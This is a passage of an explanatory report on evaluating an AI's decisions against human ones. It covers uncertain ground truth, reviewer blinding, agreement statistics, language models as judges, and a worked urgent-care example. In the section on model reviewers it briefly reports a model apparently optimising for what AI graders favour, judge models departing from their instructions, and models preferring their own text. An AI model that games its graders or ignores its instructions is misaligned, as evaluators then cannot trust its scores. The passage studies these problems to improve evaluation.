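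### When the right answer is uncertain

Reviewers' opinions often stand in for a missing fact. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studies photographs of skin conditions for which dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses. It divides the uncertainty in such labels into two parts. Annotation uncertainty comes from the labelling process, for example from inexperienced reviewers or a poor labelling tool, and more or better reviewers can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from the limits of the evidence. If a photograph doesn't show enough to tell a melanoma from a harmless growth, adding more dermatologists won't help, but a biopsy would.

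Evaluators usually combine the reviewers' lists into one diagnosis and treat it as correct. Stutz and colleagues instead used statistical models to generate many plausible versions of the correct answer from the same lists. In at least a quarter of cases, there was significant uncertainty about which of the 419 possible conditions should come first. A classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on the version used. Sorting the conditions into three levels of risk reduced the uncertainty on average, but many cases remained unclear.

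Scoring against a single label can hide a difference between two AIs. For one difficult photograph, the six dermatologists' lists pointed mainly to melanoma or to haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. One AI left melanoma out of its three suggestions, while another included both conditions. The two would have scored the same if the evaluator had settled on haemangioma as the answer. Across the plausible versions of the truth, however, the first AI's suggestions included the leading diagnosis 70% of the time, and the second's always did.

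When reviewers disagree strongly, a score can fail to distinguish skill from guesswork. If they split evenly on a yes-or-no question, an expert and a coin toss will each match a randomly chosen reviewer half the time. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an expert may score the same as a random labeller when certainty is low, and so recommends reporting results separately by how certain the reference answers are.

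Some questions have more than one acceptable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines ratings of AI outputs, such as whether a text is toxic. It contrasts forced choice, in which a rater must pick one answer, with response sets, in which a rater picks every answer that seems reasonable. The paper proves that forced yes-or-no answers alone can't reveal how many raters would have accepted both. Its model also separates accepting both answers from rater error, such as a lapse of attention.

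Guerdan and colleagues tested five language models as substitutes for human raters of online comments. The raters had to pick a single answer for each comment, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who picked "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best substitute and matched the raters' decisions about whether to allow a comment 68% of the time. When they assumed 30%, it matched them only 55% of the time, while Mistral Small matched them 84% of the time. Under the usual method, which scores models on agreement with the most common answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out best in both cases.

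A review form that offers only "AI better" and "human better" would distort a regret rate in a similar way. In the example of 1,000 claims, reviewers found 20 ties and couldn't settle 10 claims. If the form had made them choose and they had split those 30 claims evenly, the regret rate would have been 7.5% instead of 6%. The form should also offer "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate answers.

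### Errors in the standard itself

Records contain mistakes too. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of label noise, which means errors in some of the labels used to train and check a model. They use "regret" differently, for cases where a wrong label gives a false impression of whether the model made a mistake. They treated the existing labels in five clinical datasets as true, then changed some of the positive labels to negative.

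Changing 5% of the positive labels caused this kind of regret in only 2% to 3% of cases. But it left more than half of all cases in doubt, because any patient with a negative label might originally have had a positive one. Correcting for the average effect of label noise didn't solve this. In a dataset on patient deaths with 40% of the positive labels changed, a standard correction cut a model's error rate from 33.2% to 19.4%, but regret stayed at 19.5%.

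A regret rate can be about right even when many of the verdicts behind it are doubtful. Suppose the true counts are 60 regrets and 110 improvements, and the reference standard reverses a random 5% of the 170 verdicts. The evaluator would record about 63 regrets, which hardly changes the rate. But eight or nine claims would have the wrong verdict, and nobody would know which. The agency could reasonably rely on the rate, but it shouldn't discipline an officer over a single verdict without checking that claim again.

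### When the right answer is to wait

Sometimes the evidence doesn't justify either decision. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026), a study of automated job interviews, allowed the reference answer to be "defer" as well as "advance" or "do not advance". The "defer" option was meant to separate answers that reveal poor practice from answers that leave something out. An applicant who doesn't mention testing their code may still know how to test it.

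The final test used 216 invented interview answers, and the reference was "defer" for 22 of them. A system that gave numerical scores decided 71% of the answers and disagreed with the reference on 1.95% of those. A system that looked for evidence on each criterion decided 93% and disagreed on 4.5%. The scoring system's lower disagreement rate came with 62 deferrals, at least 40 of them on answers for which the reference was a decision. Disagreement rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many cases each system decided.

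Alsayed also tried withholding a decision unless three equivalent wordings of an answer all led to the same result. This deferred 11 more decisions, 10 of which had agreed with the reference. The study is weak evidence about real recruitment, because an AI model wrote the answers and AI helped prepare the reference decisions. But a "defer" option is useful in reviewing regret.

If the officer and the AI both had too little information about the housing claim, the best decision may have been to ask the employer for the payroll records. A reviewer who concludes this can then ask whether refusing or paying was the less harmful mistake. The case is undetermined only if the reviewer can't answer that question.

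### A rate for each class and a range for the total

An evaluator should report the regret rate separately for each class. The table divides the 200 disagreements in the 1,000-claim example by class, using invented figures. The cases with one-sided facts concern emergency advances that claimants must repay. Officers made 15 advances that the AI would have refused, and refused five that it would have made.

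| What could settle the case | Disagreements | AI worse | AI better | Ties | Undetermined | Regret rate over all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fact | 120 | 34 | 76 | 9 | 1 | 3.4% to 3.5% |
| One-sided fact | 20 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0.8% to 1.3% |
| Rule or standard | 56 | 18 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Values only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0% to 0.4% |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 110 | 20 | 10 | 6% to 7% |

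The lower end of each range counts none of the undetermined cases against the AI, and the upper end counts all of them. With R regrets and U undetermined cases among n eligible cases:

$$\frac{R}{n} \;\le\; \text{regret rate} \;\le\; \frac{R+U}{n}$$

The separate rows show where the total is less precise than it looks. Among the disagreements over advances, the AI could have done worse in anywhere from 40% to 65% of them. The AI's advantage is clearest where a fixed fact could settle the matter, which should reassure anyone who distrusts the reviewers' opinions.

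The improvement rate should also be reported as a range, here 11% to 12%. Even if every undetermined claim counted against the AI, the improvement rate would be 11% and the regret rate 7%, so these claims can't reverse the result.

Reporting only the lower figure would reward evaluators for giving up on difficult cases. Suppose the reviewers had found 40 regrets, 60 improvements and 20 ties, and left 80 claims unsettled. The regret rate would appear to fall from 6% to 4%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 12%. The improvement rate could be anywhere from 6% to 14%, so the review wouldn't show whether the AI or the officers did better.

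Leaving out undetermined cases is no safer, because they may differ from the rest. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 318 cases whose images three dermatologists had all judged clear enough to assess, but problems with how the published labels were organised left only 78 usable. Although the reason for the exclusions seemed unrelated to difficulty, the remaining cases were harder. The dermatologists had shown less confidence and less agreement on these 78 than on the 240 excluded.

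When a disagreement is about values, the agency can state whose priorities it is applying, which is more useful than giving a range. It might report that the AI did better in three of the four cases if paying people quickly matters most, and in one if avoiding overpayments does. Readers can then see which part of the result depends on the agency's priorities.

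## How reviewers decide which decision was better

Adjudication is the review in which people or models decide which of two decisions was better. Disagreements about a rule need much more of it than disagreements about a fixed fact. But even a factual disagreement needs some, because someone has to find the relevant record, such as a payroll record, and check it against the claim.

Clinical trials have a well-established way of doing this. A trial of a heart drug may count heart attacks, but it isn't always clear whether a patient with chest pain had one, and the patient's own doctor may know or guess which drug the patient received. Many large trials therefore have staff remove any mention of the drug from the records and send them to an endpoint committee, a group of physicians who apply a written definition without knowing which treatment the patient had. Commonly, two members review each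 event separately, and if they disagree, a third member or the whole committee decides.

An evaluator can copy most of this routine, but hiding the source is harder in a regret study because a written decision may contain many clues about who wrote it, whereas the records of a heart attack contain few signs of which drug the patient took.

Hiding from reviewers which decision was the AI's matters because bias can reverse a result. In the example of 1,000 claims, the AI did better than the officers in 110 disagreements and worse in 60. If reviewers knew which decision was the AI's and wrongly sided with the officer in 26 of the 110, they would report 86 regrets and 84 improvements. Random mistakes in both directions would shrink the AI's lead but probably wouldn't reverse it.

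### The file as it stood on the day

The first step is to restore the file to what it contained when the officer decided. A clerk who takes no part in the scoring can do this by removing everything that arrived later. Otherwise, reviewers who find an appeal letter written three weeks after the decision may blame the officer for ignoring something that didn't exist yet, and knowing how the case ended can cause outcome bias.

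This fails if the office's computer system overwrites old entries. If someone has corrected a claimant's income since the decision, the file contains a figure that neither the officer nor the AI had. Saving a copy of each file on the day of the decision avoids the problem. The copy also needs the officer's notes of anything the claimant said by phone, minus any sentence that reveals the decision.

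Evidence such as payroll records often arrives after the decision, so reviewers can work in two stages. They first judge both decisions on the original file and lock their answers, because they can't forget the later evidence once they have seen it. They then open that evidence and answer again. The first answers give a regret rate based on what was known at the time, and the second give one based on results.

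*SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones, dealt with a similar problem. Its original labels came from reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, who had read the finished papers. Experts relabelled some of the proposals from the proposal text alone, so they had much the same information as the models.

### Hiding which decision was the AI's

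Suppose the officer wrote "Refused, inc. over limit, see p/slips" and the AI wrote four full sentences citing the regulations. Removing names and times won't hide who wrote which. Reviewers may then mark the AI down because they distrust software, or up because they admire fluent prose.

The clerk can rewrite both decisions in a standard form that gives the action, the amount, the facts relied on and the rule applied. A second person should check that neither version has gained or lost a reason. Even careful rewriting can affect the comparison. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a benchmark of how well AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research. In a side experiment, researchers compared AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones in a similar style, and each side won about half the time. Baig and colleagues suspected that some of the style rules had helped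 the AI by limiting which ideas could fit them, but removing those rules did not change the result. They attributed the even split mostly to noise, because the reviewers agreed with one another only about half the time.

Leaving the style alone can also bias the comparison. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI research proposals with human papers from the same year. In blinded expert review, the AI's proposals scored below the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. A reviewer who gives marks for presentation would therefore make the AI look closer to the human researchers than it was. In the benefits office, a reviewer could similarly overrate a wrong refusal because its explanation is well written.

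The simplest way to keep the reasons from influencing reviewers' verdicts is to show them only the action and the amount, then reveal the reasons once they have locked their verdicts. Reviewers can still notice when the AI reached the right decision for a bad reason, but this doesn't change the count.

Light editing can sometimes hide that an AI wrote a text. Baig and colleagues took two AI-written research proposals, matched them to the usual structure, made small changes to the style, and entered them in a real selection round. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written either. But two proposals are a very small sample, and the selectors had no reason to look for an AI, whereas reviewers in a regret study know that every file contains an AI's decision.

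An evaluator can test the blinding by asking reviewers, after each verdict, to guess which decision was the AI's. Over 200 disagreements, reviewers who were purely guessing would get about 100 right and rarely more than 115. A score of 130 would suggest that something revealed the source but wouldn't prove it, because reviewers who believe the AI is more accurate will guess that the better decision is the AI's, and they will often be right if the AI really is better. Asking for the reason behind each guess helps to separate the two explanations, since "the phrasing" points to failed blinding, while "it applied the rule correctly" points to a guess based on the decision's quality.

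### Random order and separate scores

If reviewers always see the AI's decision first, any habit of favouring the first option becomes a bias towards the AI. Showing the two decisions in random order makes this effect cancel out over many files.

Baig and colleagues measured how much the order of two proposals affects AI reviewers. Swapping the order changed the probability a model gave each proposal by an average of up to 25 percentage points across the benchmark. Part of this was inconsistency, because some models changed their answers just as much when asked again with the order unchanged. An evaluator can average a model's answers over both orders, but the models more sensitive to order tended to score lower even after this averaging.

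Reviewers should then score alone, recording a verdict, a reason and their confidence. This keeps the most senior person, or the first to speak, from influencing the others. Reviewers should also work without an AI assistant, which could sway them as one swayed the analysts in Anthropic's trial.

Separate scoring doesn't help much if the reviewers are rushed or the question is very hard. For TASTE, ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals, with four researchers scoring each one. They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. Their initial preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

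Pairs of researchers then discussed their differences, and an AI model sorted 129 disagreements by cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing the project. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9%, one didn't know about earlier work, and in 6%, both found the text confusing. A conversation can fix these last three causes, which account for about a third of the disagreements, but researchers may weigh novelty differently without either being mistaken.

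High agreement can mislead too. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, had two reviewers check 200 actions by AI agents. They gave the same answer about correctness 95.5% of the time. But the first marked 197 actions correct and the second marked 192 correct, so they would have agreed on about 94.6% even if they had handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

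$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.955 - 0.9456}{1 - 0.9456} \approx 0.17$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first reviewer marked doubtful actions "uncertain" and the second marked them "incorrect", so they never gave the same label to an action that either doubted. They disagreed about what "correct" meant when an agent replaced an action with a safer one. *DelegationBench* therefore doesn't treat correctness as a validated measure. The same reviewers agreed 98.5% of the time on whether the actions were safe, with a kappa of 0.79.

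An evaluator should publish both figures and look closely at the few cases that someone doubted, because the regrets will be among them.

### Votes, arbiters and discussion

When the separate verdicts differ, the evaluator needs a rule for combining them. The simplest is a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers judge which of two decisions was better, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

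$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.77^3 + 3(0.77^2)(0.23) \approx 0.866$$

If three reviewers are each right 77% of the time, their majority vote is right about 87% of the time. With five reviewers, that rises to about 92%. But voting lowers accuracy if the reviewers are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time.

The gain from using a majority depends on the reviewers making independent errors. Suppose a misstated rule in their training manual makes all of them wrong in the same 23% of cases, and they are right in the rest. The majority is then right 77% of the time, the same as one reviewer. If the manual instead makes everyone wrong in 15% of cases and the reviewers' remaining errors are independent, the majority of three is right about 83% of the time. Adding more reviewers trained on the same manual could not raise that above 85%.

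AI reviewers can also share blind spots. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes a separate benchmark on Australian clinical policy in which eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to one question. An AI auditing the answer key sided with them against the official source. An evaluator who counted votes would have been very confident in the wrong answer.

Having a senior arbiter settle only the cases on which two reviewers differ takes less work than having a third reviewer score every case. If all three people are right 77% of the time and their errors are independent, the result is right 87% of the time, the same as with a majority vote, but the third person reads only 35% of the files. If the arbiter is right 90% of the time, the figure rises to 91%. The arbiter never sees the 5% of cases in which both reviewers made the same mistake. Reviewers who expect to be overruled may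 also start guessing what the arbiter thinks, so the arbiter shouldn't be their manager.

Discussion can correct mistakes that a vote would leave in place. In an influential study, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Krause and colleagues (2018) had retinal specialists grade photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes. The specialists graded alone, then discussed their differences until they agreed. Their consensus sometimes differed from a majority vote of ophthalmologists because the vote had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels. If only one of three graders notices a bulge, a majority vote will ignore it, but in a discussion that grader can point it out to the others. Because the study treated the consensus as correct, it can't show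 how often the specialists talked one another into a mistake.

TASTE gives mixed evidence that discussion improves judgements. After pairs of researchers talked, the judgements they marked as strongly confident matched those of researchers outside the pair 68% of the time. The figure was 59% for strongly confident judgements made before discussion, and averaging the two partners' scores without discussion gave 57%. Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion adds information, but each of these figures comes from 70 or fewer comparisons. Across all confidence levels, agreement with outsiders was 53% before discussion and 49% after it. Discussion seems to have helped the researchers recognise which of their judgements were solid, without improving the rest.

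After discussion, reviewers were strongly confident in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues were building a benchmark, so they could drop the rest. They also kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised agreement further. An evaluator measuring a regret rate has to keep the hard cases and count any that stay unsettled as undetermined.

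Combining the methods is probably best for most offices. Two reviewers score separately, then discuss only what is in the file and what the rules require. They may change a verdict if they record why, and an arbiter who doesn't know who held which view settles any remaining disagreements. The evaluator should keep the original scores to check whether one reviewer gives way in nearly every discussion. If so, that reviewer adds little to the final verdicts.

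### What reviewing only the disagreements leaves out

Reviewing all 1,000 claims would be expensive, so evaluators usually review only the disagreements. Medical laboratories have used a similar shortcut, called discrepant analysis, to evaluate new tests for infections such as chlamydia. They ran the new test and an older one on the same samples, then used a third test only where the two disagreed. When the two agreed, they counted the result as correct.

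Statisticians objected that this favours the new test. Before the third test, every disagreement counts as the new test's error. The third test can only remove some of those errors, because nobody rechecks the samples on which the tests agreed. The problem is worse if the third test works like the new one and tends to make the same mistakes.

A regret study that reviews only disagreements has the same weakness when it reports accuracy, but not when it compares the AI with the human. In the 1,000-claim example, the officers and the AI agreed on 800 claims and were both wrong on 30 of them. The table leaves out the 10 undetermined claims.

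| | Reviewers check every claim | Reviewers check only disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Regrets | 60 | 60 |
| Improvements | 110 | 110 |
| Officers right | 830 of 990 (83.8%) | 860 of 990 (86.9%) |
| AI right | 880 of 990 (88.9%) | 910 of 990 (91.9%) |
| AI's lead | 50 claims | 50 claims |

The regrets, the improvements and the AI's lead are the same in both columns, because a shared error affects the AI and the human equally. But checking only disagreements misses 30 of the AI's 110 errors. If a badly written rule had led both to the same wrong answer on 200 claims instead of 30, the AI would be right only 72% of the time, but the right-hand column would still show 91.9%.

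With a modest amount of extra work, reviewers can also check a random sample of the claims on which the human and the AI agreed. If they check 100 of the 800 and find that four were decided wrongly, the evaluator can estimate that about 32 of the 800 were. Mixing these files in with the disagreements also stops reviewers from assuming that at least one of the two decisions must be a mistake.

### Language models as reviewers

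A language model acting as the reviewer can read 200 files in an afternoon. Whether its verdicts are good enough depends heavily on the task, and the evidence from tasks without a checkable answer is discouraging.

TASTE contains 92 pairs of proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the models that Baig and colleagues tested, matched the expert label 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. Each model's score has a margin of about ten points either way. Fable 5 scored only 48% when set to think briefly, so its extra reasoning seems to have helped. The rerun in November 2026 showed no sign of progress. Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

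Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. This is an estimate because often no single outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. For each proposal, they randomly chose a score from one of two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person behind the label, then checked which proposal scored higher. Agreement was 83% where an outside researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. Both figures measure agreement with another expert's opinion, not how often the researchers were right about which project would succeed.

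The models scored poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions told them not to. Their explanations seemed to rest on this in 42% of cases where both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% where the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one. The models may have been responding to something real that the experts had decided to ignore, but they weren't applying the evaluator's standard when they departed from their instructions.

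Weak reviewers also distort a regret rate predictably. The next table shows what reviewers would record, on average, for the benefits office's 60 regrets and 110 improvements if they were equally likely to misjudge either kind.

| Reviewers' accuracy | Regrets recorded | Improvements recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 110 |
| 87% (majority of three) | 66.7 | 103.3 |
| 77% | 71.5 | 98.5 |
| 60% | 80 | 90 |
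| 50% (coin toss) | 85 | 85 |

A reviewer who guesses at random would find that any AI, good or bad, does about as well as the officers. A model reviewer may be much better at judging benefit claims than research proposals, so the evaluator has to measure its accuracy on claims that people have already settled carefully.

The wording of the instructions can also matter a great deal. In tests against the experts' labels, *SoundnessBench* found that Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, caught only 5.4% of weak proposals with a standard prompt. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 55.6%, but the share of sound proposals it recognised fell from 100% to 74.4%. With a model like that, an evaluator could get almost any regret rate by trying several prompts and keeping the one that gave the result they preferred.

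Epstein tested how much freedom a model reviewer should have, using methods from wargaming, where referees have long had to rule on moves that have no correct answer. In 378 player actions from nine games, the player stated the odds of success, a referee set a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only the referee. One player claimed a 60% chance, and the roll was 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and gave no bonus, so the same action failed.

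Epstein then ran the same referees a second time. The second run changed 2.9% to 6.1% of outcomes when Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 could only adjust the rulebook's numbers, and 13.5% to 15.9% when they set the numbers themselves. Replacing one model with the other added only about three points to that, and nine games are too few to confirm the difference. How much freedom the referee had therefore seems to have mattered more than which model it was.

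A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions rose by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out. A regret rate can also stay steady while individual verdicts change, so an evaluator should run a model reviewer twice and report how many verdicts changed, as well as whether the rate moved. This matters most for conclusions that depend on a few cases. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings and shifted in all four of Epstein's referee reruns, while another depended on 190 and shifted in only one.

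The panel also gave little indication of when its rulings were unreliable. Outcomes changed about equally often whether its members were close to agreement or far from it. Members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a regret study, reviewers like these would report no undetermined cases, which would make the regret rate look more certain than it is.

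Epstein's study measures consistency rather than accuracy. A referee who always repeated the rulebook's answer would be perfectly consistent even if the rulebook were bad. Epstein planned to have two human wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI's rulings, but had not done so when the study came out. The study therefore doesn't show whether the freer referees made more mistakes or corrected mistakes in the rulebook. Epstein, who runs a consultancy that designs wargames, acknowledges that the results may not carry over to ordinary grading of AI work.

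Model reviewers may also favour some writers over others. Epstein cites earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that language models prefer their own text, and that the preference is stronger in models that are better at recognising it. An AI therefore shouldn't review its own decisions, and using a model from the same family is risky. The system being tested may also have learned to write what a model reviewer likes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. That is another reason to hide the AI's explanation until the reviewer has given a verdict.

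Models are more useful for work that a person can check quickly, such as finding the relevant payslip or flagging a document with the wrong date. They can also score every file alongside the human reviewers, and people can then recheck the files where the scores differ. But if people recheck only those files, they will miss any mistakes that the model and the reviewers both made, as happens in discrepant analysis.

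### When the AI knows more than its reviewers

Suppose the AI is right in all 170 of the benefits office's clear disagreements, and the reviewers are right 77% of the time. The reviewers would record about 39 regrets, a rate of 3.9% over all 1,000 claims, although the true rate is zero. Improving the AI further couldn't lower that figure. As the AI gets better, reviewers' mistakes account for a larger share of its apparent regrets.

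Reviewers can also make the opposite error. An AI that knows the regulations better than they do can defend a wrong decision convincingly, and they may accept it if they can't find the flaw.

More time helps with both. The experts who overlooked the AI authorship of the two proposals had limited time to read them, and Baig and colleagues think their result partly reflects the limits of hurried review. An evaluator can give a random sample of the verdicts to a panel that has more time, includes specialists and can consult outside records. Suppose the panel rechecks 20 of the 60 regrets and finds that the AI was right in eight. The original regret rate was then probably much too high, but the panel must also recheck a sample of the improvements, because if it rechecked only the regrets, it could find mistakes that had hurt the AI but none that had helped it.

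Reviewers can often check a reason they would never have thought of. An officer may not notice that one line of a payslip is back pay from an earlier year, but can phone the employer to confirm it once the AI has pointed to the line. Breaking an explanation into claims like this, each of which someone can confirm or refute, lets people judge work they couldn't produce themselves. This doesn't help much when the AI's case depends on a general impression of the file that nobody can break down.

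When a case depends on a fixed fact, records still show which decision was better, however clever the AI is. Baig and colleagues note that other studies have judged research ideas by how the resulting experiments turned out, instead of asking experts to predict the results. An agency can run a similar check by randomly choosing whether to follow the AI or the human in a small share of their disagreements, though this only compares their average results.

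The evaluator can also mix in claims whose correct answer is already known from a tribunal ruling or a completed investigation. If reviewers often side against the AI when it was right on these claims, their other verdicts against it deserve less trust. These claims should be about as hard as the disputed ones, which is difficult to arrange because settled claims tend to be easier.

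## Computing the rate: 461 urgent-care visits worked through

The benefits office is invented, but counts from a real clinic allow the same calculation. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI's advice with physicians' decisions in 461 online urgent-care visits. The study wasn't designed to measure a regret rate, but its results are detailed enough to calculate one.

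Patients of the clinic, Cedars-Sinai Connect, open an app and answer about 25 questions from an AI. The AI, built by K Health, uses the answers and the patient's medical record to suggest a diagnosis, prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and decides what to do. The AI is a set of specialised prediction models and rules, and the visits took place in June and July 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the general-purpose models of 2026.

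The clinic had 1,023 visits from adults with acute symptoms in that period. Zeltzer and colleagues kept the 733 that involved respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, because earlier work had found the AI accurate on these. They then dropped 94 visits with incomplete records, 133 in which the AI withheld most of its advice, and 45 handled by someone other than a physician.

A visit counted as "concordant" only if the AI and the physician matched on the type of diagnosis, the prescription and its dose, the laboratory tests, and both urgent and non-urgent referrals. Of the 461 visits, 262 were concordant and 199 were nonconcordant.

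Four physicians with at least ten years' experience acted as reviewers. Two of them separately read each visit's questionnaire, video transcript and decisions, which took about 20 minutes. They scored the AI and the treating physician on a four-point scale:

- **Optimal:** the right diagnosis and treatment that follows guidelines, such as ordering a urine culture for someone with repeated urinary infections
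- **Reasonable:** for example, ordering a bacterial culture for a sore throat with few signs of bacterial infection
- **Inadequate:** for example, prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection
- **Potentially harmful:** for example, not sending someone with eye pain and a suspected foreign body to an emergency department

If the two reviewers' scores for either the AI or the physician differed by more than one level, a third reviewer joined them. The three discussed the visit, then each recorded a final score without having to agree.

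### Weighting the reviewed visits

The reviewers read all 199 nonconcordant visits and 85 concordant visits that Zeltzer and colleagues picked at random from 262. This saved time, but nonconcordant visits made up 70% of the reviewed visits and only 43% of the full sample. Weighting corrects for this by counting each reviewed concordant visit as 262/85, or about 3.08, visits and each nonconcordant visit as one.

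A visit with three reviewers also shouldn't count for more than a visit with two, so each reviewer's pair of scores gets an equal share of the visit's weight:

$$w = \frac{\text{visits in the group}}{\text{visits reviewed in the group}} \times \frac{1}{\text{reviewers of this visit}}$$

Suppose three reviewers read a nonconcordant visit. Two score the physician higher than the AI, and one scores them equal. The visit then adds two-thirds to the count of regrets and one-third to the count of ties. This method averages the reviewers' opinions instead of assigning each visit a single verdict, so the study's counts are fractional, such as 52.2 visits in which the AI did worse.

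Leaving out the weights would distort the result. If all the regrets came from nonconcordant visits, dividing 52.2 by the 284 reviewed visits would give a regret rate of 18.4%, compared with 11.3% when dividing by all 461 visits.

### Four rates from one table

The table gives the weighted percentage of visits with each pair of scores. Some totals are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| AI's advice | Physician optimal | Physician reasonable | Physician inadequate | Physician potentially harmful | All |
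|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 58.3 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 2.5 | 77.1 |
| Reasonable | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 9.1 |
| Inadequate | 5.6 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| Potentially harmful | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| All | 67.1 | 12.1 | 16.1 | 4.6 | 100 |

The cells below the diagonal are regrets, because the AI scored lower than the physician. They add up to 2.7 + 5.6 + 0.5 + 2.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 11.3%. The cells above the diagonal are improvements and total 20.8%. The cells on the diagonal are ties and total 67.9%.

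Stricter definitions of "worse" use fewer of the cells:

| What counts as worse | AI worse | Physician worse |
|---|---|---|
| Any departure from the physician's plan | 43.2% | none, by definition |
| A lower score | 11.3% | 20.8% |
| A lower score that is inadequate or potentially harmful | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| Potentially harmful when the other was not | 0.9% | 2.8% |

Acting on the AI's advice would have changed some part of the plan in 199 of the 461 visits (43.2%). The reviewers scored the AI lower than the human in at most 52 of those 199, so they scored it equal or higher in at least 147 (74%).

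The 11.3% is the regret rate with no tolerance for small differences. It includes visits in which the physician's plan was optimal and the AI's was reasonable, a difference that may not matter much to the patient. The 8.6% excludes those visits, so it is the better figure for a clinic that wants to know how often the AI would have replaced a better plan with a substandard one. The 0.9%, or about four visits, is an estimate of how often the AI would have introduced a risk of serious harm that the physician avoided.

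In another 5% of visits, the AI and the physician tied at "inadequate" or "potentially harmful", and none of these rates includes those shared failures.

### Where the physicians did better

In 111 of the nonconcordant visits, the scores differed and at least one was inadequate or potentially harmful. The AI did better in 71 of these and the physician in 40. The reviewers noted their reasons, which Zeltzer and colleagues sorted into types.

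Physicians most often did better by avoiding unnecessary trips to an emergency department, which they did in 8% of the 111 visits. In another 6.2%, the patient's story changed between the questionnaire and the video call, and only the physician heard the new version. In 4.4%, the physician could see something that corrected the AI's diagnosis, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. Zeltzer gave The Jerusalem Post the example of a patient with COVID-19 who reports shortness of breath. A physician may work out that this is mild congestion, while the AI has only the questionnaire answer.

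The AI's largest advantage was in cases where the physician skipped a useful test or treated without good reason (22.8%), followed by departures from guidelines (16.3%). Zeltzer and colleagues conclude that the AI was better at identifying critical red flags. The evidence is thin if they mean the category with that name, because the physician missed something in about five visits and the AI in about three. The difference in missed referrals for in-person care is clearer, at 15.2% for physicians and 5.9% for the AI.

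The AI's lead also came largely from urinary complaints. In those visits, it did better than the physician 40.8% of the time and worse 9.2%. In respiratory visits, the figures were 15.9% and 11.7%, and in vaginal visits both were 14.4%. Urinary visits made up about a fifth of the sample but accounted for about two-thirds of the AI's net lead. Without them, the AI's improvement rate would be about 16% and its regret rate about 12%.

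### What the physicians saw and what the reviewers knew

Physicians could read the AI's advice by scrolling down, so the clinic was not running the AI in shadow mode. Nobody recorded whether physicians read the advice. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, called this its "major uncertainty" in a statement that ConsultantLive quoted. Zeltzer told Medical Economics (2025) that the study measured the accuracy of the recommendations, not their effect on physicians.

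Zeltzer and colleagues think their results are a conservative estimate of how much the AI could improve care. That is plausible for the improvement rate, but physicians who followed the AI would have lowered the measured regret rate too. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* raises a similar problem with a study of 102,059 virtual primary-care visits. Clinicians in that study chose the AI's top diagnosis 60.9% of the time after seeing its output, so the figure measures their agreement with the AI rather than its accuracy.

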